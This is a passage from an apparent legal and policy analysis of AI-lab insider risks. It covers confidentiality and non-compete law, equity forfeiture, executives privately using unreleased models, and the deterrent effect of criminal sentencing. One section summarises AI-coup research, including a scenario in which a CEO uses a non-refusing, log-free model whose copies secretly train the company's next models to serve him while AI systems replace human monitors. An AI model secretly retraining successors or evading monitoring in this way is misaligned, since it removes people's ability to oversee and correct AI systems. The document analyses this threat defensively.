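A confidentiality clause that covers everything an employee learned on the job forces anyone who obeys it to leave the profession. *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020) concerned a man who had spent his career in statistical arbitrage, a kind of computerized trading. His contract defined as confidential any information "used or usable in" that business, with few real exceptions. A California appeals court held that the clause was in effect a non-compete, because it would permanently bar him from the field, and refused to enforce it.

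Courts elsewhere have reasoned the same way. Taranto cites the First Circuit's 2020 decision in *TLS Management v. Rodriguez-Toledo*, which applied the policy against overbroad non-competes to an overbroad confidentiality agreement.

A clause is probably enforceable if it names the kinds of information it protects and excludes public knowledge and the employee's general skill. A departing researcher would attack the words "know-how" and "techniques" in xAI's definition. The clause is ordinary if those words mean xAI's unpublished recipe for reinforcement learning, but it would be hard to distinguish from the one in *Brown* if they mean everything a researcher learned there about reinforcement learning. A developer has good reason to draft narrowly, because a judge who finds a clause too broad may refuse to enforce any of it, including the part that protects the weights.

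### Non-competes in California and elsewhere

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession", with a few exceptions, mainly for people who sell a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to add an exception for narrow or reasonable restrictions.

Two more laws took effect on 1 January 2024. One makes non-compete clauses void wherever and whenever the employee signed them, forbids employers to try to enforce them, and lets employees sue for damages and legal fees. The other makes it unlawful to include a void non-compete in an employment contract, and required employers to tell current and many former employees that theirs had no effect. The legislature was responding to companies that kept using clauses they knew were void, which employees who don't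 know the law may obey anyway.

The reach of the first law is uncertain. Suppose a researcher signs a one-year non-compete in New York, where courts enforce reasonable ones, and then accepts a job in San Francisco. A California judge would refuse to enforce the clause, but a New York judge might grant an injunction, so the result could depend on which side sues first. State laws are also diverging. Minnesota banned new non-competes in 2023, while Florida passed a law in 2025 that lets employers enforce non-competes of up to four years against some highly paid staff.

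In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a national rule banning almost all non-competes. According to the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), the rule would have voided 30 million existing contracts and overridden the law of every state. It never took effect. A federal judge in Texas set it aside that August, finding that the FTC lacked the authority to make it. On 5 September 2025 the commission, by then chaired by Ferguson, who had voted against the rule, decided three to one to drop its appeals. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the agency will challenge individual agreements instead. State law therefore still determines whether an AI developer can keep a researcher from joining a rival.

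### Long waits at Google DeepMind

Google cannot enforce a non-compete against its engineers in California, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. TechSpot reports that British courts enforce non-competes that are a reasonable way to protect an employer's legitimate interests. According to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, former employees told Business Insider in 2025 that six-month non-competes were common, including for people who worked on the Gemini models, and that senior researchers could face a year. Google called the terms standard for the market.

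The reports came after Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice president at Microsoft AI, wrote on X that someone from DeepMind contacted him in despair every week about how to escape these terms. He advised against signing them. He had an interest in the matter, since Microsoft was competing for the same researchers.

DeepMind also used long notice periods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*. A non-compete begins when the job ends, whereas a person on notice is still an employee who draws a salary and owes the employer loyalty, even if told to stay at home, which the British call garden leave. A researcher may prefer a notice period to a non-compete because of the pay. An employer can also defend it more easily, since a judge is more willing to keep someone out of work for six months if they are being paid. California's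 ban on non-competes does not obviously help an employee on notice, because it protects people who have left a job.

Delaying a researcher's move to a rival can protect a training method even if the researcher remembers all of it. If methods still improve as fast as they did until 2023, the computing power needed for a given result falls by about 40% in six months and 65% in a year. After a year of garden leave, the methods a researcher remembers may be worse than those the rival already uses. Delay does not protect secrets that go out of date more slowly, such as chip designs, or stop someone who has already copied a file.

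It has not kept people at DeepMind either. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 alone the lab lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other well-known researchers to a startup. Current and former staff attributed the recent departures partly to cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and to the chance to get stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public.

### Equity that an employee can lose

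Most AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. This is lawful, and it can do more than a non-compete to keep people from leaving. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, allegedly would not yet leave for a venture in Saudi Arabia because he had unvested stock.

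Shares give an employee less reason to stay once he can sell them. xAI says it arranged for buyers to purchase about $7 million of Li's shares in the summer of 2025, partly to keep him. According to the company, he received the second payment on 25 July, the day he copied the files.

OpenAI went further and threatened to take back equity that employees had already earned. In a May 2024 Vox article quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Kelsey Piper reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company and could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who did not sign promptly risked losing vested equity that could be worth millions of dollars. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) describes this term as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

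Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He conceded that its exit papers had contained a provision for doing so, but said he had not known about it. A few days later, Vox published documents that contained the provision and bore the signatures of Altman and other executives, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported. One letter gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release in order to keep the equity.

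OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not canceled their vested equity and would not. It released them from their promises not to criticize the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would drop such clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would not enforce promises not to recruit its staff. Former employees still had to keep its technical secrets. A critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, alleges that Anthropic's severance agreements had similar clauses against criticism, and that Anthropic gave them up only after OpenAI was criticized.

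These clauses were about criticism, but a company could use similar ones against people who join a rival. It could cancel their shares without suing, and the former employees would have to go to court to get them back. California's supreme court refused to allow a similar forfeiture in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), where a retired employee had lost his pension for working for a competitor. Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, is more permissive. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), its supreme court upheld an agreement under which departing partners forfeited money if they competed, reasoning that they remained free to compete if they accepted the loss. A California developer could not easily get Delaware's rule by choosing Delaware law in the contract, because California law lets most employees who live and work in the state reject that choice unless their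 own lawyer negotiated it.

A clause that takes back equity from someone who copies weights should be easier to defend than either of these, since it penalizes theft and leaves people free to change jobs.

### Researcher B under contract

Researcher B, who left for another developer and still remembers an unpublished training method, breaks the confidentiality agreement by explaining the method at the new job. The old employer would probably also win a trade secret claim, but the contract claim survives some of B's best defenses to that claim. If B shows that the method had too little value as a secret, or that the old employer guarded it carelessly, the method may not be a trade secret, but B still promised not to disclose it. If someone else had already published the method, B is probably not liable under either claim.

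In California the agreement cannot stop B from taking the job. In London B might have to wait six months or a year, and in New York a judge would ask whether the restriction was reasonable.

Ownership of B's next invention is harder to determine, because it depends on when B thought of it and whether it uses the secret method. If B thinks of an improvement after starting the new job and does not draw on the secret method, the old employer has no claim to it under *Whitewater*. If B thought of it in the last week at the old job and kept quiet, it belongs to the old employer, though B's memory may be the only evidence. *Whitewater* did not decide who owns an improvement that an employee conceives after leaving but builds on the secret method, because nobody in that case had used confidential information. The new employer would be wise to have B record when each idea arose, and to keep B away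 from the most closely related work for the first few months.

After *xAI v. OpenAI*, the new employer can ask B ordinary interview questions about past work. If the new employer knows about B's agreement and presses B to break it, the old employer can try to sue the new one for inducing the breach. But in California, the state's trade secret statute displaces many such claims when they are based on the taking of secret information.

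### Money, an injunction and the people who signed

A developer that proves a breach can recover its losses from the breach. Those losses may be very hard to prove when B described a method in an afternoon, and California does not allow punitive damages for breaking a contract. Many employees also could not pay a large award.

An injunction is often more useful. Employees who sign xAI's agreement accept that any violation would cause "immediate and irreparable injury" and that xAI can seek an injunction without posting a bond, which usually protects the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A judge does not have to accept either term and will normally want evidence of the harm.

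An employee cannot be imprisoned just for breaking an employment agreement, though a judge can jail someone for defying an injunction. Prosecutors may use a signed agreement as evidence that an employee knew the weights were secret and had no right to copy them, but they still have to prove a crime.

The agreement also binds only those who signed it. Yeh, Alleshouse's partner in the surfing business, had never worked for Wave Loch and had no obligations to it. The foreign-backed company that received weights from Engineer C is in the same position, so the developer could sue C for breach but would need trade secret law to sue the company.

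## Using a secret model without taking it out of the company

Executive D has probably signed an employment agreement like everyone else's, but takes nothing out of the company. D has permission to use an unreleased model and runs it on the company's own servers to choose personal investments. A simple argument suggests that this can't be theft:

1. Trade secret law protects the owner of the secret.
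2. The owner is the company.
3. A company acts through its executives and board.
4. Anything they approve is therefore not theft, however much it harms the public.

The argument mostly works for leaders who have their board's informed approval. It fails for D, because nobody but D approved the private use.

### Who the owner is

Trade secret law protects owners rather than the public. Even section 1831, which doesn't require injury to the owner, covers only unauthorized taking. If a company's board openly sold model weights to a foreign government, the sale would probably not be economic espionage, though it might violate export controls.

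However, the company is not always the only owner. The U.S. Code defines the owner as whoever holds rightful title to the secret or a license in it, so a cloud provider with a license to the model may also count as an owner. Business customers also own the secrets they type into a model. Unless the customers' contracts allow it, an executive who has an internal model search their confidential prompts for investment ideas could be liable to them, even if the whole board approved.

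### Whether private use is misappropriation

A person can misappropriate a secret under the DTSA without taking it out of the company, by using it "without express or implied consent" after learning it under a duty to limit its use. Permission to run the model for work is not consent to run it for private trading, especially if company policy forbids personal gain. But if executives routinely use unreleased models to plan holidays and do their taxes, and the company knows and never objects, D can argue that the company gave implied consent to private use in general.

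D's better defense is that D never used the secret. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), Intel had run software that another company had allegedly built with Silvaco's stolen source code. A California appeals court held that running the finished program was not using the source code, just as eating a pie is not using the recipe. D saw only the model's answers and may know nothing about its weights. The developer could reply that a finished program runs without its source code, whereas the computer reads the weights every time the model answers. It could also point out that many courts define use to include any exploitation of a secret that enriches the defendant. If the developer won, it could claim D's trading profits as unjust enrichment even if it had suffered no loss.

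Section 1832 fits D less well. Its list of forbidden acts includes stealing, copying and sending a secret, but not using one. Prosecutors would have to argue that D "appropriated" weights that never moved, and that D knew this would injure the company. Running a model for an evening may injure nobody, unless it takes computing power the company needed.

### Computer fraud and ordinary fraud

The CFAA probably doesn't cover D either. D's account is allowed to run the model, and the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren* that an improper motive does not make permitted access a crime. Another part of the act, explained in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Computer Fraud*, covers fraudulently obtaining the use of a computer if that use is worth more than $5,000 in a year. This offense also requires access without authorization or beyond it, so it probably doesn't cover D, even though running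 eight AI chips for nine days would pass the threshold if each chip costs $3 an hour.

Tampering with the model, for example by secretly retraining it to favor D's interests, would put D in more legal danger. The CFAA separately forbids intentionally causing damage without authorization. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), the Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had deleted his employer's files before quitting. His job allowed him to delete files, but not to do this damage. Corrupting a model's weights looks similar. However, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on hidden changes to AI models, describes the CFAA as "legally untested" against authorized employees who subvert models.

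California's section 502, which also covers unauthorized use of data, may fit D better.

Federal prosecutors would most likely bring ordinary fraud charges. In May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, according to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. He allegedly used an internal tool to look up Google's top-trending searches of 2025, then bet on them on Polymarket, a prediction market, weeks before Google published the list (CBS News, *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*). Fortune (2026) puts the maximum sentence at 50 years.

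This approach dates back at least to *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), in which a Wall Street Journal reporter had tipped off a stockbroker about the paper's upcoming columns. The Supreme Court treated the unpublished columns as the newspaper's property and upheld the reporter's fraud convictions, although the paper had lost no money.

The case against D would be harder to prove than the one against Spagnuolo. Spagnuolo allegedly looked up facts in his employer's files, whereas D may have asked a model to analyze public data. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that an unreleased model's answers are themselves the company's confidential information.

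Telling the company first could defeat one kind of securities fraud charge. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court explained that the charge requires deception, and that a person who tells the source of confidential information that they plan to trade on it has not deceived that source. The Court added that the trader might still be liable under state law for disloyalty.

### The duty of loyalty

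Executives and directors owe their company a duty of loyalty, which means they may not use its property or their position to enrich themselves at its expense. The company can enforce this duty without a written contract, and it doesn't have to show that anything was secret or that D lacked access.

In the classic case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), Charles Guth, the president of the candy company Loft, used its money, staff and factory to build up Pepsi-Cola, which he had acquired for himself. Delaware's supreme court made him hand over his Pepsi shares. A Delaware court applied similar reasoning to confidential information in *Brophy v. Cities Service* (1949), where an employee had traded on his company's plans to buy its own stock. The company could claim his profits without showing that it had suffered a loss. If D used $10,000 of computing time to make $20 million, the company could therefore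 ask for the $20 million.

If the company won't sue, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit on its behalf. In Delaware, the shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because too many directors are involved in the misuse or beholden to people who are. Any money recovered goes to the company. Such suits offer weak protection against secret misuse because a shareholder must first find out about it. They also protect the company's interests, so a shareholder who profits from the misuse has little reason to bring one.

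### Is Executive D guilty?

D has almost certainly breached the duty of loyalty and probably the employment agreement. The developer has a plausible but untested claim against D under the DTSA. D probably hasn't committed theft of trade secrets under section 1832 or violated the CFAA. If D hid the trading from the company, the most realistic federal charge is wire fraud, which would be based on that deception rather than on taking the model and could lead to prison.

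### One employee, a faction or the whole leadership

An employee who breaks the company's rules cannot use the company's consent as a defense. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said an employee had changed Grok's instructions in violation of its policies, according to Newsday (2025). It also said the change had circumvented its code review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The public noticed because Grok was posting on social media, but outsiders would not have seen a change to a model that only xAI's staff used.

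Cases involving a faction of senior people are harder to judge. Suppose the chief executive and the head of security use an unreleased model to run a friend's election campaign and hide this from the board. Their titles don't make this the company's decision. Executives have authority to conduct the company's business, and courts generally don't treat something they do purely for themselves as the company's own act. But the two could get an engineer's help without recruiting an accomplice by saying it was a confidential company project. An engineer who reasonably believed them would have a good defense.

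If the whole board knows the facts and approves, the company has consented. Directors who approve something for their own benefit can still face a shareholder suit, and they can't authorize the company to commit crimes. If directors used the model to break into a government's computers, prosecutors could charge them with hacking. But asking a model how to weaken a regulator or win over a general may not be a crime in itself, so much of the preparation for a seizure of power could be lawful.

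### Who would complain

Prosecutors usually depend on the victim to report a trade secret theft and supply the evidence. Google found Linwei Ding's uploads in its own logs, and the case against Anthony Levandowski grew out of Waymo's lawsuit. Prosecutors can demand a company's records, but they first need a reason to look. When a company's leaders are misusing the model, the suspects are the same people who would normally report a theft to the FBI.

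A company can choose to handle a matter privately even when it is plainly the victim. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes how OpenAI fired an employee for using the company's confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. xAI didn't say what happened to the staff behind an unauthorized change to Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

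An employee could complain, as could a director whom the executives had deceived. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, also gives the state some information. According to Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. A risk assessment also need not record who used a model or what they asked it to do.

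SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include unauthorized access to weights that leads to death, injury or property damage, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Access authorized by the board wouldn't fall into that category, but it might fall into another if the harm were severe enough.

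### Founders who ask for a license

Suppose a developer's founders want to leave with their best researchers and start a new company. They can't take the weights or unpublished methods without permission, but they could ask the board to license the technology to them. If the board agrees, their licensed use isn't theft, and as license holders they may be able to sue anyone who steals the technology from them.

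Microsoft made a comparable arrangement with the AI startup Inflection in March 2024. It hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, most of it for a license to Inflection's models and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Because Inflection agreed to the arrangement, conduct that might otherwise have led to a trade secret suit was lawful.

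The agreement is less secure if the founders control the board that grants it. Other shareholders could argue that the price was unfair, or that the founders hid the technology's value. A court might cancel the license, but until then the founders would have a strong defense to a claim that they used the secrets without consent.

The board may also have little choice about granting a license. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which already had a license to much of OpenAI's technology. Within days, the board agreed to reinstate him. A board that expects to lose nearly all its staff may grant a license it would otherwise refuse, and trade secret law still treats that as consent.

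### Exclusive access and seizures of power

An executive could use a capable enough model for much more than investments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a government. Coup leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that can do the work of those soldiers and officials would remove this check.

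Davidson and his coauthors are particularly worried about leaders with exclusive access to the most capable systems. Without taking a model out of the company, the head of an AI project could set a vast number of copies of it to work on strategy, weapons design or hacking while everyone else had weaker models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that companies use internally, similarly warns that developers could acquire cyberweapons and intelligence capabilities like a state's, but without democratic checks.

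AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which a chief executive has access to a version of the company's model that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He already has many administrative permissions and gets the rest by telling a few compliant employees that he is investigating spies. Copies of the model then secretly train the company's next models to serve him. The scenario assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that nobody can reliably check a model's goals. The project's team guesses that, if AI systems themselves don't take over, there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator.

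This chief executive could not rely on the company's consent because he has deceived his staff and hidden the plan from the board. He has probably broken several laws, but nobody finds out in time to enforce them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

Still, a ban on taking models out makes a secret plan harder to carry out. A leader who could copy the weights to a private data center could choose everyone who worked there. If the model has to stay on the company's servers, he must hide a lot of computing from engineers, security staff and accountants, or win them over. If each person who learns of the plan has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 14% with three people and 64% with 20. The threat of prosecution also gives engineers a good reason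 to refuse a boss who asks for a copy of the weights.

This protection will weaken as AI agents take over the work of those engineers and security staff. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, copies of the model do the retraining and other AI systems do most of the monitoring, so few people could notice. Keeping the model inside the company would then help only if logs that the chief executive couldn't alter or switch off went to someone outside his control, such as an independent auditor.

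## Whether the threat of punishment stops insiders

An engineer whose boss asks for a copy of the weights has a good reason to refuse, since making one is a crime. Nobody can count how often that fear prevents a theft, because a theft that never happened leaves no trace. But it is possible to check what the fear depends on. The argument that punishment will stop Engineer A from taking weights to a rival has five premises:

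1. A knows that the law forbids it.
2. A expects the developer to find out.
3. A expects prosecutors to bring charges and win.
4. A expects the penalty to outweigh the gain.
5. US courts can reach A.

If any of these is false, the threat of prison deters A much less. Loyalty or conscience would keep most engineers from stealing a model anyway, so the argument matters mainly for the few who might.

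### What insiders know about the law

Almost everyone who works with model weights knows they are secret, because they have signed an agreement that says so, but far fewer know the penalties for taking them. Gary Kleck and colleagues interviewed 1,500 residents of large US counties for *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005). People's beliefs about how likely and how harsh punishment was had almost no relation to the actual figures where they lived. If Congress raised the maximum sentence for trade secret theft from 10 years to 20, many engineers would probably never hear about it.

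An insider may also think that copying files breaks a company rule rather than a law. Linwei Ding's lawyer made this argument at his trial, telling jurors that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted Ding, but an engineer who reasons the same way beforehand won't be thinking about prison.

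Developers can easily correct this mistake by telling staff what happened to people like Ding. It is harder to correct in the case of Researcher B, who remembers an unpublished training method, because even lawyers disagree about where B's general skill ends and the former employer's trade secrets begin.

### The chance of getting caught

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. He found little evidence that making long sentences longer prevents crime. Someone who doesn't expect to get caught has no reason to think about the sentence, and a tenth year in prison is so far off that people give it little weight.

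Most of that research is about policing and street crime. AI engineers might respond more to penalties because they are used to planning ahead and have well-paid careers to lose. But the evidence on business crime isn't encouraging. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), by Sally Simpson and colleagues, found no consistent sign that punishment alone deterred companies or their staff. Combining it with measures such as regular inspections worked better.

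In the known cases, companies took very different lengths of time to notice a theft. xAI says it found Xuechen Li's upload after 17 days. Google took about ten months to discover Anthony Levandowski's downloads and 19 months to find Ding's first upload. Peter Williams, an executive at the defense contractor L3Harris, stole at least eight components of secret hacking tools over three years, according to the US Department of Justice. These are all thefts that somebody eventually found, and nobody knows how many others there have been, so we can't use them to estimate what share of thieves get caught.

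Deterrence depends more on A's beliefs about the developer's monitoring than on how good the monitoring is. If A has seen security staff question a colleague within an hour of an unusual download, A will probably expect the same treatment.

### From discovery to conviction

Criminal cases over trade secrets are rare. In *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), the law professor Andrew Kim counted 190 cases, with 276 defendants, between 1996 and 2020, or fewer than eight cases a year. Companies sue much more often. David Levine and Christopher Seaman counted 486 federal lawsuits with a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) in that law's first year.

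Some companies don't report a theft because they fear bad publicity or don't want to discuss their secrets in court. Prosecutors also turn cases down. Under Justice Department policy, they should consider how much harm the theft did, whether a foreign government was involved and whether the owner could sue instead. An engineer who leaves with a few design documents is therefore more likely to face legal action from the company than a federal criminal investigation.

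Those figures are a poor guide to what would happen if someone stole the weights of a leading model. The FBI searched Ding's home about a week after Google found his uploads, even though he had taken no weights. Prosecutors would be eager to take a case involving weights because of the attention AI now gets in Washington.

Once prosecutors bring charges, they usually win. About 90% of federal defendants pleaded guilty in 2018 and fewer than 1% were acquitted, according to the Pew Research Center. Economic espionage is much harder to prove, as Ding's case showed, but prosecutors can often bring an easier charge. John Harold Rogers, a former Federal Reserve adviser, received three years in prison in July 2026 for lying to investigators who suspected him of sharing confidential data with Chinese operatives, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-US Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case*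 (2026). His sentence was about three times as long as Ding's.

A thief's chance of conviction depends on how often developers detect thefts and prosecutors bring charges, as well as on how often prosecutors win. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer detects half of all thefts, prosecutors charge three in ten of the thieves it detects, and they convict nine in ten of those they charge. The chance of conviction is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 13.5%. Winning every case would raise it only to 15%, while detecting every theft would double it to 27%.

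### How a loss in dollars becomes months in prison

Federal judges begin with the sentencing guidelines, which convert the facts of an offense into levels, and the levels into a range of months. The guidelines are advisory, so a judge can choose a sentence outside the range, but not above the statutory maximum.

Theft of trade secrets starts at level 6. The judge then adds levels for the loss. Two more apply if the thief knew the secret would leave the country, or four if the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A guilty plea usually takes off two or three. For a first offender with no other adjustments, the loss alone has this effect:

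| Loss | Levels added | Total level | Recommended sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 0 to 6 months |
| $1 million | 14 | 20 | 33 to 41 months |
| $60 million | 22 | 28 | 78 to 97 months |
| $500 million | 28 | 34 | 151 to 188 months |

The last range is above the ten-year maximum for a single count, so a judge could impose it only on someone convicted of several counts.

The dollar thresholds rose on 1 November 2026 to account for inflation, for the first time since 2015, according to the US Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026). Adding 14 levels now takes a loss of more than $750,000, up from $550,000, as Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* explains. The commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment* estimates that the change would have lowered the sentences of 1,680 people in fiscal year 2024. Ding was sentenced two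 months before the new thresholds took effect, although the law firm ArentFox Schiff pointed out in *Inflation as Good News* (2026) that lawyers could ask judges to consider them early.

Levandowski's case shows how a sentencing range is calculated. He agreed that the loss was up to $1.5 million, which under the old thresholds added 14 levels and brought him to level 20. His guilty plea reduced that by three to level 17, which carries a range of 24 to 30 months. Prosecutors asked for 27 months, and the judge gave him 18.

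### What the owner has lost if it still has the file

A developer whose weights A has copied can go on selling its model, so judges have to decide what, if anything, it has lost.

Under the sentencing guidelines, the loss is the harm the theft caused or the harm the thief intended, whichever is greater. When estimating the loss from a trade secret theft, a judge may consider what the owner spent developing the information or how much of its value the theft destroyed. Prosecutors usually prefer to use development costs because they are large and the owner has records of them.

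Appeals courts have been wary of using development costs to measure the loss. Yihao Pu copied secret trading software and data from two financial firms that had employed him. A trial judge put the loss at about $12 million, based on the cost of development, and sentenced him to three years. The Seventh Circuit threw out the sentence in *United States v. Pu* (2016) because the judge had not found that Pu intended to cause a loss close to that amount. In *United States v. Xue* (2022), a scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline had sent its secrets to associates at a Chinese startup she had helped to found. The Third Circuit upheld a finding that the loss was zero.

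Ding's lawyers also argued that there was no actual or intended loss, which would make his range zero to six months, the first row of the table, according to MLex. Prosecutors relied on the loss they said he had intended, but they had little trial evidence to support it. They had offered none that Ding forwarded the secrets to anybody, The Wire China reported. Judge Vince Chhabria's sentence of one day less than a year was roughly double the top of the defense's range, but far below what a loss in the millions would have suggested.

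Suppose Engineer A copies the weights of a model that cost $500 million to train, and the FBI arrests A before anyone uses them. The sentencing guidelines recommend more than ten years in prison if the judge counts the training cost as the loss, but six months at most if the judge finds no loss. A could hardly know in advance which sentence to expect. The loss would be much easier to prove if the rival had used the weights and taken $60 million in profits from the developer, as in the earlier example.

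The table also measures only money. If a stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon, the danger to the public might be unrelated to the developer's profits. A judge can consider such harm when choosing the final sentence. Benesch's *New Sentencing Guidelines for Economic Crimes Effective November 1, 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments also give more weight to victims' non-economic injuries, but those injuries differ from a risk to the whole public.

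### What thieves have actually received

| Defendant | What he took | Prison sentence | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski (2020) | A document tracking Google's self-driving project | 18 months, none of it served because of a pardon | $95,000 fine and $756,499 restitution |
| Chenguang Gong (2025) | Designs for missile-detecting sensors | 46 months | $100,000 fine and $77,408 restitution |
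| Peter Williams (2026) | Hacking tools meant for the US government and its allies | 87 months | $1.3 million forfeited, as well as a house and cryptocurrency |
| Guy Galanti (2026) | A design for a machine that tests chip wafers | Time served, about nine and a half months | Not reported |
| Linwei Ding (2026) | Google's designs for AI chips and supercomputers | One day less than a year | Nearly $190,000 restitution and a fine |

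Gong's sentence was almost four times as long as Ding's, even though Gong pleaded guilty to one count and Ding was convicted of seven at trial. Gong moved more than 3,600 files from his employer's systems to three personal storage devices in about four weeks, over 1,800 of them after he had accepted a job with a competitor, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Some of the files contained designs for sensors that detect nuclear missile launches. He had also applied repeatedly to Chinese government talent programs. He was never convicted of economic espionage, but prosecutors argued at sentencing that he had a long history of stealing technology to benefit China's military.

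Prosecutors described the trade secrets Gong took as among his employer's most important and worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But his plea agreement put the intended loss, which can differ greatly from a secret's value to its owner, at more than $3.5 million. That placed him only two rows above Levandowski in the sentencing guidelines' loss table, a difference of four offense levels.

The sentence in the Arizona case was less lenient than it sounds. Galanti, a senior manager at a company in Scottsdale, secretly sent photos, information and software to a man who ran a competing business in Taiwan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. The material concerned a design that helps a testing machine find microscopic defects on glass wafers. A judge sentenced him to "time served" in June 2026, but he had been in custody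 since the previous September, nearly as long as Ding's sentence requires.

Cooperation can greatly shorten a sentence. Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, received 120 days in 2024 after prosecutors asked the judge to reduce his sentence because he had helped them, according to the court's minutes in *United States v. Xiaolang Zhang* (2024). He had been indicted more than five years earlier.

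Williams's sentence is probably the best guide to what someone who stole and sold dangerous model weights would receive. He was an executive who took software that his employer could still use and sold it to a Russian broker. Unlike Ding, he admitted causing a large loss, which Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) puts at an estimated $35 million. If a court saw an AI model mainly as a commercial product that the thief had never used, Ding's sentence would be the better comparison.

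The maximum sentences that prosecutors announce are a poor guide to either outcome. Each theft count against Ding carried up to ten years, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), so in theory he could have received 70 years.

### Comparing the penalty with the gain

Williams sold his employer's secrets for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Suppose a buyer offers Engineer A $4 million for a copy of the weights. Assume A would give up $2 million to avoid each year in prison, and that a conviction would also cost A $4 million in legal fees, fines and lost earnings. A one-year sentence then costs A $6 million, and a seven-year sentence costs $18 million. The figures for A are invented, and only the relationship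 between them matters.

| Chance of conviction | Expected penalty, one-year sentence | Expected penalty, seven-year sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.06 million | $0.18 million |
| 13.5% | $0.81 million | $2.43 million |
| 25% | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $9 million |
| 75% | $4.5 million | $13.5 million |

With a one-year sentence, the expected penalty exceeds the $4 million gain only if the chance of conviction is above 67%. With a seven-year sentence, the chance has to be above 22%. The earlier illustration used a 13.5% chance of conviction, which is below both thresholds.

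In this arithmetic, doubling a seven-year sentence raises the expected penalty by 78%, almost as much as doubling the chance of conviction would. Doubling a one-year sentence raises it by only a third. Nagin's findings suggest that people respond much more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence, so the right-hand column probably overstates what a long sentence achieves. But the table also treats A as indifferent to risk. Someone who already earns a million dollars a year and has a family may refuse even a 5% chance of prison, whatever the expected value. The table also leaves out the jobs and reputations that thieves can lose without being prosecuted. Li lost his offer from OpenAI within weeks.

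A large enough payment can outweigh the threat of punishment. On these numbers, a $50 million offer would leave A better off even if a seven-year sentence were certain, unless the court took the money back. Some insiders also act for reasons other than money, which the table leaves out. They may believe that everyone should have the model, or a foreign government may have threatened their families.

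### Insiders beyond the reach of US courts

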